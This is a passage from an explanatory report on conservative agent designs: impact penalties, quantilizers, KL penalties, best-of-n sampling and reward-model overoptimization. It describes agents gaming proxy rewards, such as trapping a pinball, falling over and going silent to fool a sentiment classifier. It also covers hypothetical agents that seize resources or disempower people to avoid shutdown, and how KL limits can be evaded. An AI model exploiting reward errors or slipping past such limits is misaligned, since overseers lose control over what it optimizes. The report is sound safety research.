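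In a separate set of runs on the first task, Turner and colleagues varied the number of training levels. Side effects tended to increase with more levels, but even the worst AUP setting caused fewer than PPO. Raising the final λ to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. Using more than two auxiliary goals gave poor results, the opposite of what happened in the gridworlds, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

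These early results concern side effects, and none of the four SafeLife tasks tested whether the agent would seek power. Later work has borrowed parts of the method. The vat experiments by Tong and colleagues in 2025 used random goals but counted only losses. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* applies a penalty of the same form to language-model agents, but it replaces the agent's prospects with scores from overseers, so it doesn't test limiting power either.

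### Objections to limiting power

Choosing good auxiliary goals could be as hard as writing the reward correctly, an objection Lindner and colleagues raised about choosing future tasks. Turner replies that random goals often suffice, because the same events affect an agent's ability to achieve many different goals. The gridworld results support this, but the SafeLife results do so only partly. When the researchers replaced the learned auxiliary goal with a random function of the screen, AUP cut side effects by 48% on the task with randomly appearing cells but made little difference on the others.

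In the comments on her post, Vika suggested weighting the states by what an agent can infer from how people have arranged the world, as in the method of Shah and colleagues. That may help with pigeons and cats. For power, the set would mainly need to include goals that benefit from money, access or staying switched on, and a designer can probably choose those without knowing much about human values.

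Some tasks require power. An agent that has to raise money for a hospital can't succeed without controlling more money, at least for a while. The designer could lower λ, but this would also reduce the penalty on every other gain in power. The designer could instead give the agent what it needs at the start. The stepwise baseline includes power the agent already has, so AUP wouldn't penalize the agent for keeping it, but would penalize the agent for spending it, because AUP also counts losses. Penalizing only gains would avoid this, but the agent could then break vases without penalty. The agent could also plan the fundraising while people hold the money, which works as long as the task doesn't require the agent to act quickly or alone.

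Designers might include the agent's own goal among the auxiliary goals to catch forms of power that are useful only for that goal. This penalizes ordinary work toward the goal only slightly, because the agent could have done the same work a moment later. Suppose a task is worth 1 on completion and takes ten steps, with γ = 0.99. If the agent starts now, its prospects are worth 0.99^10, or about 0.904. If it waits one step, they are worth about 0.895. The penalty before scaling is the difference, about 0.009.

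Unfortunately, the same arithmetic keeps the penalty for gaining power small whenever the opportunity stays open. If the password file remains available, an agent that does nothing now can copy it on the next step, so its prospects are almost as good as if it had already copied the file. When waiting leaves the situation unchanged and auxiliary rewards lie between 0 and 1, taking such an opportunity adds at most 1 to the penalty for any goal, although with γ = 0.996 the prospects themselves can be worth up to 250. Looking several steps ahead helped in the off-switch test because the opportunity soon disappeared, but it wouldn't help with a file that stays available. An agent could also build a second agent to hold power on its behalf.

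The inaction baseline would penalize a slow accumulation of power more heavily, because the penalty at every later step would cover everything the agent had gained since the start, not just the latest addition. But that baseline also brings back the incentive to offset.

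## What does a limit on departure from a base policy guarantee?

To penalize change or power, a designer needs a formula for the agent's effect on the world or on its own prospects. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2015) instead needs a base policy, such as the behavior of people who do the same job, and limits how much more likely the agent is than the base policy to take any given action.

### How a quantilizer chooses

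The base policy gives each available action a probability p(a). The agent ranks the actions by proxy utility and keeps those at the top, stopping when their combined base probability reaches q. It then picks one of them at random, in proportion to p, so an action above the cutoff has probability p(a)/q and an action below it has none. An action that straddles the cutoff gets whatever probability is left. With q = 1, the agent imitates the base policy. As q approaches 0, it becomes an agent that maximizes proxy utility among the actions the base policy might take.

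Take MIRI's example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market, with some invented numbers. Nearly 68% of human traders' trades gain nothing, 30% make $10,000 and 2% make $50,000. One trade in a million makes $1 million by crashing the market, which costs everybody else $500 million. The proxy utility counts only the trader's profit. The table gives averages per trade, in thousands of dollars:

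| Agent | Chance of a crash | Profit | Profit minus damage to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator (q = 1) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| q = 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 18.0 | 13.0 |
| q = 0.02 | 1 in 20,000 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| q = 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 50.1 | 0.1 |
| Maximizer | certain | 1,000 | −499,000 |

Moderate quantilizing works well here because it selects the excellent trades while a crash stays unlikely. Halving q from 0.02 to 0.01 adds about $50 to the average profit and $25,000 to the expected damage. A designer who saw only the profits would have no warning before the first crash, which would come after about 10,000 trades on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, compares the quantile to a knob that seems to improve performance while increasing risk, until the agent fails, possibly suddenly.

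### The guarantee

Write Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. For every action,

Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

E_Q[c] ≤ E_p[c]/q.

The expected cost of using the quantilizer is therefore at most 1/q times the expected cost of using the base policy. The bound holds even if the designer doesn't know what c is. For example, c could be how much worse an action leaves the world than doing nothing would, judged by everything the designer cares about but forgot to write down.

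If c is 1 for a disaster and 0 otherwise, the expected value of c is the probability of the disaster. A disaster with a probability of one in a million under the base policy has a probability of at most one in ten thousand under a quantilizer with q = 0.01. But the guarantee is only relative to the base policy. If people cause some kind of harm in one decision out of 50, multiplying that probability by 100 gives an upper bound of 2, which offers no protection because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

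Taylor also proved that no other rule for choosing actions achieves more expected proxy utility while keeping this guarantee for every possible cost. To see why, suppose that all the cost lies on a single action. The expected cost then rises by the same factor as that action's probability. Since any action could be the costly one, a rule that keeps the guarantee can't raise any action's probability by more than a factor of 1/q. Within that limit, the agent gets the most expected proxy utility by raising the probabilities of the highest-scoring actions by the full factor of 1/q until the total reaches 1, as a quantilizer does.

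The random choice is essential. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers agents that pick the one action with the best weighted sum of proxy utility and resemblance to human demonstrations. If actions vary continuously, like the angle of a joint, then any exact action has a base probability of zero. An agent that picks it for certain has no bound on its hidden cost, however human the action looks. (The KL penalties that developers use for language models limit an average departure from the base policy rather than the largest one.)

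### Ordinary actions with vast effects

A quantilizer, like the agent that imitates busy surgeons, can stay within its limit and still change a great deal. If central bankers raise interest rates at 20% of their meetings, a quantilizer with q = 0.2 or less could raise them at every meeting. The limit also restricts harmless actions that the bankers rarely take. For example, if they announce a decision in rhyme once in a billion meetings, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most once in ten million.

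The bound restricts good actions as much as bad ones. If human researchers would propose a particular cure for cancer once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 proposes it at most once in ten thousand.

In return, the designer avoids several problems with measuring change. Professional painters asked to paint all cars pink use brushes and spray guns, and they don't obscure the owners' vision afterward. An agent quantilizing over what painters do would rarely use self-replicating paint or hide its work, even though nobody has told it which consequences are acceptable. The agent also has no penalty to reduce by offsetting. MIRI gives the example of an AI that could cut cancer rates by increasing the rate of some other terminal illness. If the base policy would very rarely do that, the AI is unlikely to do it, however well the action scores.

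### Repeated decisions

The guarantee covers one decision, and it weakens quickly if the agent quantilizes each of many decisions separately. Taylor shows this with two games. In each, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount, and the base policy picks numbers uniformly at random.

A quantilizer with q = 12.5% in each of the two games always names a number above 0.875 in both. The base policy does that in one attempt out of 64. If all the hidden cost lies in those pairs, the agent incurs on average 64 times the base policy's cost, although the bound for a single game is a factor of 8.

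The agent could instead quantilize the two games jointly, by ranking pairs of numbers. The best 12.5% of pairs are those that add up to at least 1.5. Only one in eight of these has both numbers above 0.875, so the expected cost is 8 times the base policy's, which is the most the guarantee allows. The joint agent earns about 1.67 on average, less than the 1.875 earned by the agent that treats the games separately.

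For n separate decisions, the worst-case factor is (1/q)ⁿ. With q = 0.5, it passes a million after 20 decisions. To keep the total factor at 100 over 20 decisions, the agent would have to choose from the best 79% of actions each time. Over 1,000 decisions, it would have to choose from the best 99.5%, which is barely different from imitating the base policy. Quantilizing a whole course of action at once avoids this compounding, but the agent then has to compare complete plans in advance, and there may be far too many to compare.

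The problem is much milder if costs are *additive*, meaning that the total cost is the sum of a separate cost for each decision. The expected cost of each decision then rises by at most a factor of 1/q, and so does the expected total. For example, an agent might break one vase in every thousand decisions instead of one in every ten thousand.

Taylor describes a case where assuming that harms are additive would be disastrous. A trading AI buys or sells one share of Google every minute, and the base policy chooses between the two at random. Another computer records a 0 for every purchase and a 1 for every sale, and after a million trades it runs the record as a program. If the trades spelled out the source code of a hostile AI, that AI would start running. No single trade is suspicious, since the base policy would make it half the time. A designer who assumed additive harms would conclude that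 this sequence is at most twice as harmful as random trading, even though the base policy would almost never produce it. Quantilizing each trade separately wouldn't write the program either, because the agent ranks each trade by its profit. The example shows only that the additive assumption can permit a catastrophe, and Taylor asked whether some assumption between the two would allow separate decisions and still rule out the program.

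### Decisions that lead to one another

In most tasks, each action also affects what the agent can do next. Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilizers to this setting, for worlds with a finite number of states. The hidden cost becomes an unknown penalty for each state, which the agent incurs for as long as it stays there. Let z(s) be the share of its time that the agent spends in state s, with later time counting for less, and let z₀(s) be the share under the base policy. Kosoy's *quantilal policy* maximizes

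average reward − η · max over s of z(s)/z₀(s).

The second term is the worst expected penalty the agent could incur, given that the base policy's expected penalty is η. The agent never enters a state that the base policy never visits, because the ratio there would be infinite.

Suppose the base policy spends 90% of its time in a state worth nothing, 9% in a state worth 1 and 1% in a state worth 3, and the agent can divide its time freely. When η is above 0.12, the agent does best by imitating the base policy. When η is between 0.02 and 0.12, it spends ten times as long as the base policy in each of the two rewarding states and no time in the worthless one. When η is below 0.02, it spends all its time in the state worth 3, which is 100 times the base policy's share.

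This gives the designer a way to set the strength of the limit. If η is the average amount by which the proxy overestimates the base policy's results, the agent's true performance is guaranteed to be at least the quantity it maximizes. The designer still has to estimate η, but can do so from ordinary human behavior, without imagining what a powerful agent might do.

Kosoy proved that a quantilal policy can depend only on the current state if later rewards are discounted at a constant rate. Unlike an ordinary maximizer, it may have to choose actions at random. Her follow-up, *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, gives a method for finding the policy exactly in polynomial time, so the calculation isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary planning.

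The method assumes the agent knows how its world works and that penalties add up over time. It would not cover Taylor's trading program unless the state included a record of every trade so far, and a million trades have 2^1,000,000 possible records. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) had earlier studied quantilizing agents for problems where the reward signal may be wrong. It left open when an agent could adjust its cutoff as it learns.

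### When the proxy is wrong in both directions

Taylor's guarantee concerns harms that the proxy leaves out. A proxy may also leave out benefits, and Carey worked out how this affects the choice between quantilizing, imitating and maximizing. An action's true value is its proxy utility plus a hidden part, which can be positive or negative. Carey assumes that the hidden part averages at least −k over human demonstrations, on the grounds that a teacher who forgets to mention a requirement will still mostly satisfy it when demonstrating the task.

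| Hidden part of an action's value | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Never above c, can be arbitrarily bad | Quantilizing |
| Never below −c, can be arbitrarily good | Maximizing or imitating, depending on the numbers |
| No limit in either direction | Imitating |

In the first case, the quantilizer's true performance is at least

E_Q[U] − k/q − (1 − q)c/q.

In the trading example, k is $500 and c is 0, because no trade has a hidden benefit. With these values, the formula gives exactly the last column of the earlier table for the imitator and the three quantilizers. If trades might also have hidden benefits of up to $1,000, the guarantee for q = 0.02 falls from $25,000 to −$24,000. This is because the demonstrations could include much larger hidden losses, offset by hidden benefits so that the average hidden loss is still $500, and the quantilizer might select the trades with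 hidden losses and drop those with hidden benefits.

If losses have a limit, a designer willing to accept the worst possible loss might as well maximize. Imitation guarantees an average hidden loss of k in all three cases, because its actions have the same mix of losses and benefits as the demonstrations. Carey proves that if neither losses nor benefits have a limit, any strategy other than exact imitation could do arbitrarily badly.

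This result strengthens an objection that Taylor herself raised. Most ordinary human actions may turn out either very good or very bad in the long run, through chains of events that nobody can follow. Suppose one action in a hundred does $1 million of good and another one in a hundred does $1 million of harm, so the base policy breaks even on average. If the harmful action has the highest proxy utility, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses it every time. Nobody would consider this agent safe, but it satisfies Taylor's bound, which allows expected harm (ignoring the good) to rise a hundredfold, from the base policy's $10,000 to $1 million.

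For this to happen, the proxy has to favor the harmful actions over the beneficial ones. If an action's distant consequences are unrelated to its rank, hidden good and hidden harm also balance out on average in the top 1%. That lack of relation is plausible for the effects of one trade on next year's weather. It is less plausible when causing harm raises the proxy score, as with the market crash. So a quantilizer can still be useful when the hidden effects have no limits, but its safety then depends on an assumption about the proxy, the part the designer was least sure of.

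### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks, each with a deliberately flawed proxy. In Mountain Car, an agent has to drive a car out of a valley as quickly as possible. In Hopper, it has to keep a one-legged robot upright and moving forward. In a video pinball game, it can earn points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table, which Carey treated as behavior the designer doesn't want.

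For each task, a neural network learned to copy human play. The imitator learned from all the recorded attempts, and the quantilizers only from the fraction q with the highest proxy reward. A reinforcement-learning agent maximized the proxy.

| Task | Proxy reward | What the maximizer did | Human attempts | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of finishing | 901 | Somewhat worse |
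| Hopper | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over | 3,835 | Much better at q = 0.01, little different at higher q |
| Video pinball | Game score | Trapped the ball | 380 | Somewhat worse |

Quantilizers and plain imitation both beat the maximizer on all three tasks, but imitation beat the quantilizers on two of them. The paper's abstract overstates these results when it claims that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks.

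The pattern is also the reverse of what the theory predicts. The guarantee applied only to Pinball, because the hidden part of the score could only lower it. The guarantee did not apply to Hopper, but leaning forward was correlated with good performance in the human attempts, so selecting runs by the proxy also selected better ones.

A shortage of data may explain part of the pinball result. The theory assumes that the agent knows the base policy, whereas these agents had only samples of it and had to approximate even those. With q = 0.01, a quantilizer learns from about 38 attempts in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in pinball. In pinball, lowering q didn't even reliably raise the proxy score, so the networks were not reproducing the attempts that Carey had selected. The experiments are therefore a better test of copying a few good examples than of Taylor's guarantee. (The description of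 the methods gives a range for q of 0.125 to 0.5, but the results include 0.1 and 0.01.)

### Does added power cost an equal amount of safety?

Outside a simulation, the designer also has to find a base policy. The LessWrong entry *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a design that could be built. The AI safety researcher Adam Jermyn suggests a way to build one in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*. A developer trains a language model on human writing and prompts it to describe how a good and capable person would do the task. The model's answers serve as the base policy, and the developer draws many of them and keeps the best.

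Jermyn doubts that this achieves much, because he thinks a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. One sample is about as safe and capable as a good person, so it won't solve hard problems in quantum chemistry. With more samples, the best answer might come from a biologist more brilliant than any alive, whose inventions could do more harm, or from a simulated AI that is pretending to be a good biologist. Such answers are rare in the base policy, but a small q makes them more likely to be selected.

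Jermyn also thinks the method takes too much compute. Finding an answer in the top fraction q takes about 1/q samples. A hundred samples therefore narrow the options by a factor of 100, or 6.6 halvings, and a million give only 20. He expects developers would gain more by training a larger model for longer.

Power and risk do rise together, but not always at the same rate. In the trading example, going from imitation to q = 0.02 multiplies the expected damage by 50 and the profit by only 12.5, yet the net result is seven times better because the damage started so low. Halving q again to 0.01 adds almost no profit and wipes out the benefit. Whether quantilizing is worthwhile depends on how common good actions are compared with disastrous ones, and Jermyn's argument doesn't settle that.

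A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than *maximizers*, not safer than the model they sample from. He or she was less worried about filtering than about a base policy that was unsafe to begin with, and suggested training a second model on the filtered answers to reduce the expense. Taylor's proof requires only that the average cost under the base policy be finite, contrary to another comment's claim that the guarantee fails unless hidden costs have an upper limit. Carey's theorem requires an upper limit on hidden benefits.

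Another suggestion was to feed the model's answers back into its training, so that its version of a pretty good biologist gradually improves. Jermyn didn't find this very comforting, because gradual improvement could still lead from an average human to a dangerous system. As with repeated decisions, the changes in probability can multiply. If each round of training kept the best half of the answers, some could be 1,024 times as likely after ten rounds as at the start. Jermyn doesn't address Taylor's targeted-impact version of the quantilizer, which he says he couldn't follow.

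### Does a quantilizer behave like a maximizer?

According to one argument, quantilizers perform about as well as maximizers that can output only a few bits. A maximizer that must describe its strategy in n bits could number a list of about 2ⁿ randomly sampled strategies and output the number of the best one. That strategy will probably be in the top 1/2ⁿ of the distribution it was sampled from, so the maximizer does about as well as a quantilizer with q = 1/2ⁿ. Conversely, if the base policy favors strategies with short descriptions, the best n-bit strategy is common enough for such a quantilizer to find it. Researchers had already judged that restricting an AI's output isn't enough to make it safe, so on this view quantilizing isn't enough either.

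The argument shows that the two agents can score equally well on the proxy, but that doesn't make them equally dangerous. If the list contains samples of human behavior, the maximizer is also unlikely to choose something from it that people almost never do. The danger comes from a base policy over short computer programs, because programs that start a powerful maximizer might be fairly common among them. Starting one would be extremely rare among the things office workers do in a day.

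Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extend Turner's earlier theorems on power-seeking to agents that don't maximize. They use the video game Pac-Man as an example, where the player can die to a ghost, reach a cherry or reach an apple. If a scoring ranks death highest, swapping death's score with either the cherry's or the apple's gives a scoring that favors survival, so there are two such scorings for each one that favors death. A maximizing agent therefore chooses survival in two thirds of the ways of assigning three different scores to these outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the same tendency to keep options open holds for quantilizers with a *uniform* base policy, which makes every option equally likely.

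A base policy taken from people isn't uniform. Suppose it dies to the ghost 98% of the time and reaches each fruit 1% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 then survives at most 4% of the time, whatever the scores are. If people rarely seize power, Taylor's bound limits how often a quantilizer does. Turner and Tadepalli's more general theorem covers every rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities. It doesn't cover a quantilizer with a human base policy, which also depends on how often people choose each option. Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, goes further and argues that such theorems fail to establish the sort of power-seeking that would threaten humanity.

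A quantilizer might also abandon its method of choosing actions. *Embedded Agency* points out that it has no special reason to keep that method when it improves itself or builds another agent. MIRI answers that handing decisions to a maximizer would be bizarre under the base policy, so a quantilizer would seldom do it. This argument works when the agent imitates surgeons or traders, but it works badly when the agent imitates machine-learning engineers, because their ordinary work includes building systems that maximize a score.

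### Aiming for enough

A designer could also give the agent a goal that it can fully satisfy. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes work by SatisfIA, a research project on agents whose goals are constraints, called *aspirations*, instead of a quantity to maximize. In the trading example, an aspiration might be to earn between $40,000 and $60,000. That range excludes the crash, which earns $1 million, whereas a quantilizer never excludes the crash, because it ranks the most profitable trade first.

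However, an aspiration gives no protection against a disaster that earns $50,000. Its protection also depends on whether the aspiration applies to every result or only to the average. An agent that had to earn $50,000 on average could meet that target by crashing the market 5% of the time and doing nothing otherwise.

The project's researchers prefer to use general safety criteria, including measures of power such as AUP, to choose among the plans that satisfy the aspiration. They don't propose a random choice because finding those plans in a complex environment with many steps may take too much computation, unless the agent can work one step at a time, and because dangerous plans may not be rare enough for a random choice to avoid them. Every plan the agent considers already achieves the goal, so it doesn't have to trade safety against a higher score. But the safety criteria bring back the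 problem of measuring change or power, which quantilizers avoid, and the researchers are still looking for approximations to the measures that are too hard to calculate exactly.

A modest goal can still conflict with what people want. Critics imagine an agent whose goal is only a few trillion paperclips but which expects people to shut it down, giving it a reason to disempower them first. The researchers reply that a system should reject such a task, and that people might have to approve each plan of the most powerful systems. They describe aspirations as potentially necessary for safety, but not a complete solution.

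## Does staying close to a base policy work for language models?

Quantilizers are still mostly theoretical, but developers have used a related limit to train language models for years. A chatbot starts as a model that predicts text and then learns to imitate good answers. Further training pushes it toward answers that score well, often with a penalty for moving away from the base policy, which is the model as it was before this further training.

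### The KL penalty

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Its score is the proxy utility U. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective, which is to maximize

E[U(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here y is an answer, π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers π gives, measured in *nats*. If every answer π gives is ten times as likely as it was under π₀, the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

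A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers usually spread the penalty over the tokens, while the reward model scores only the finished answer. Developers add the penalty because a reward model makes mistakes, and a policy that maximizes only the reward model's score may exploit them.

### Why a KL limit is weaker than a quantilizer's

Suppose the starting model takes a harmful action with probability 10⁻⁹. Training raises this to 0.1 and scales down all other actions evenly. The KL divergence is

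0.1 · ln(0.1/10⁻⁹) + 0.9 · ln 0.9 ≈ 1.84 − 0.09 = 1.75 nats.

If all the hidden cost lies on that action, the expected cost has risen by a factor of 10⁸. A quantilizer makes each action it keeps 1/q times as likely, so its KL divergence from the base policy is ln(1/q). This divergence is 1.75 nats when q is about 0.17, and the quantilizer then multiplies any expected cost by at most about 5.7.

The two limits differ so much because KL divergence averages logarithms. The natural logarithm of 100 million is about 18, and that 18 has a weight of only one tenth in the average.

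In the trading example, the quantilizer with q = 0.02 had a KL divergence of 3.9 nats and crashed the market once in 20,000 trades. An agent that maximizes expected profit with its KL divergence capped at 3.9 nats would crash the market in about a third of its trades, because crashing it is the most profitable way to use the allowed divergence.

If the reward is bounded, a fixed penalty for moving away from the base policy guarantees a limit on how much more likely any answer can become. The policy that maximizes the RLHF objective gives each answer y a probability proportional to π₀(y) · e^(U(y)/β), where π₀ is the base policy, U is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty. If U runs from 0 to 1, no answer can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was under the base policy. That factor is about 22,000 with β = 0.1. With β = 0.01 it is about 10⁴³, which is too large to give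 any protection.

### Best-of-n sampling

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and keep the best of several answers, as in Jermyn's proposal. In *best-of-n sampling*, the model generates n answers to a question, and a program returns the one with the highest score from a reward model.

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the base model and returns the one that scores highest. It can return an answer y only if y is among those n samples. Each sample is y with probability π₀(y), so the chance that y appears at least once is at most n · π₀(y). No answer therefore becomes more than n times as likely as it was under the base model, which is the same worst-case guarantee as a quantilizer with q = 1/n.

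Best-of-100 sampling stays closer to the base model than a quantilizer with q = 0.01, but it gets slightly less proxy utility. If no two answers tie, the best of 100 ranks on average at the 99th percentile of the model's answers, while the quantilizer averages the 99.5th. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 100, that is about 3.6 nats, compared with 4.6 for the quantilizer.

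The guarantee covers one selection, so if an agent uses best-of-n at each step of a long task, the worst-case factors multiply, as they do for a quantilizer.

### What happens when a model pursues the score harder

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI measured how true performance changes as a model moves away from its base policy. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimized a language model's answers for a proxy's score, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, and tracked the gold score.

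The gold score first rose and then fell, even though the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d),

where α and β are constants fitted to each reward model (this β is not the penalty strength). The researchers chose the first formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

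According to that formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the best result came at n = 32, for example, the gain would be gone by n = 60,000. A designer who sees only the proxy score cannot tell where the peak is.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance.

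At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping the training earlier. It also widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, and the researchers set it to zero in all their other experiments. They warned that this result might depend heavily on the training settings. They also noted that a very small, well-aimed change could substantially alter a model's behavior within a small KL budget, as in the calculation with the 10⁻⁹ action.

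*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn from human comparisons without a separate reward model. The exact effect of the amount of data is still unknown. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect.

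### Rare but enormous errors

A reward model may be slightly wrong about most answers and wildly wrong about a few. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes when a KL penalty can work despite such errors. In the paper, the proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. The result depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. An error is *light-tailed* if the chance of it exceeding t shrinks at least exponentially as t grows, and *heavy-tailed* if that chance shrinks more slowly.

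Suppose the starting model's chance of a reward error above t is 1/t². A policy could produce errors of at least a million in one answer out of 100,000, which would add at least 10 to the average reward with a KL divergence from the starting model of only about 0.00015 nats. If the chance is e^(−t) instead, the same change requires about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, as in the first case, some policy reaches any given average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Since this policy behaves like the starting model almost all the time, its true utility can be no better than the starting model's, however high its reward.

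If the error instead has light tails and is independent of the true utility, and the true utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true utility without limit. Kwa and colleagues concede that independence doesn't seem to hold in practice. The falling gold scores that Gao and colleagues found suggest the same, because gold scores can't fall under these assumptions.

Quantilizing doesn't solve the problem of a heavy-tailed proxy either. Kwa and colleagues also analyze a quantilizer, an agent that chooses at random among the answers scoring above a threshold. Under somewhat stronger conditions, as the threshold rises, the agent ends up selecting for errors and its average true utility returns to that of the base policy.

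To see which case applies, the researchers tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 chatbot-written texts with the larger one. Most of the score distributions looked roughly like a bell curve, which is light-tailed, but the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

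They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. So these two reward models didn't allow a large gain in reward for a small divergence from the base policy, although a different reward, such as money earned, might. A designer can rule this out by capping the reward for each answer.

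Even with heavy tails, training might not find the policies in the proof. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that an ordinary KL penalty would let both the reward and the divergence grow. They worry more about a fixed cap on KL. Once the reward is large, a model under a cap gains more by making its rare errors more extreme than by keeping its other answers good.

### When the base policy is itself a prediction

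So far, this report has treated the starting model as trusted. But a language model only approximates what people would write, and it gives some probability to things people would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a capable agent can exploit this.

Training an imitator ensures that it gives a reasonable probability to whatever people did, but it may also give a reasonable probability to things people would never do. Suppose people never take a certain action and the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator but an infinite KL divergence from the human policy.

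The main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of what it has seen and gives more weight to shorter ones. Suppose something happens that has never happened before. For every program that predicts human behavior, a slightly longer one makes the same predictions until this event and then predicts whatever actions maximize the reward. Both programs fit past behavior equally well, so the longer one gets less weight only because of its extra length. If the extra part takes 30 bits, the imitator gives the switch a probability of roughly 2⁻³⁰, or one in a billion. An agent could then make the switch with certainty and have a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 21 nats over its whole lifetime.

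More training data helps very little. As the imitator sees more data, the complexity of the simplest event that is still new to it grows, but more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

A quantilizer with the same imitator as its base policy would do much better in this example. If it applied q = 0.01 to its whole lifetime, it would make the one-in-a-billion switch at most once in ten million lifetimes. But its guarantee would still be relative to the imitator, and the people being imitated might never have made the switch.

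Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation of 256 tokens, and Mixtral served as both the student and the base policy. A small automatic classifier scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. A fixed penalty per token proved hard to tune, so the researchers capped the agent's total divergence from the base policy at 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

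With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then went silent too, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies. It used most of its budget at the start. Once a conversation is silent, Mixtral predicts more silence, so staying silent uses almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent did the same, but less completely.

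| Comparison, judged by GPT-3.5-turbo | Share of pairs in which the first was better |
|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 20-nat agent | 88.7% |
| Mixtral against the 10-nat agent | 84.7% |
| 10-nat agent against the 20-nat agent | 82.3% |

If the base policy shows a behavior once in 22,000 conversations, an agent can make that behavior certain with a KL divergence of 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, so the agent's behavior had probably moved further from that of real people than from Mixtral's. Longer conversations with the same limit on total KL divergence didn't make the silence rarer, and with a limit of 20 nats it became more frequent. A low KL divergence *per token* is therefore a poor sign of safety in a long task.

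The result was bad but not dangerous, and the researchers say both Mixtral and the training were too weak to show the full failure. The experiment does show that an agent can use a modest KL budget to redirect a language model to a simple pattern.

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator instead, which keeps a set of plausible models of the people being imitated and assigns each action the lowest probability found in any of them. If three models put the chance of an action at 30%, 20% and 0%, the imitator uses 0%, and an agent with any finite KL limit can never take that action. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. If the true model is in the set, a KL limit relative to this imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the people themselves. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently,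 and Cohen and colleagues could not test it.

### Limiting the states an agent reaches

A limit on each action can also miss a change that builds up over time. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a program that controls a diabetic patient's insulin. Its proxy utility includes the cost of insulin, so it gives slightly less each time than the base policy would. Every dose looks ordinary, but the patient's glucose level ends up far outside the healthy range.

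They therefore limit the *occupancy measure*, which is the share of time from Kosoy's quantilal policy, counted separately for each action in each state. Kosoy penalizes the largest ratio between the agent's share and the base policy's, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues penalize an average of that ratio, the *chi-squared divergence*:

χ² = average of (agent's share / base policy's share) − 1,

where the average is over the states and actions that the agent visits. Without a logarithm, rare disasters weigh more. Raising an action from 10⁻⁹ to 0.1 gives a χ² of about ten million. With χ² capped at 4.7, the value for the quantilizer with q = 0.17, the action's probability could rise only to about one in 14,500. That is far better than under the KL limit, though still far above the quantilizer's six in a billion.

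The paper also proves a guarantee for proxies that are roughly right under the base policy. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward there. If we measure both rewards in standard deviations, then

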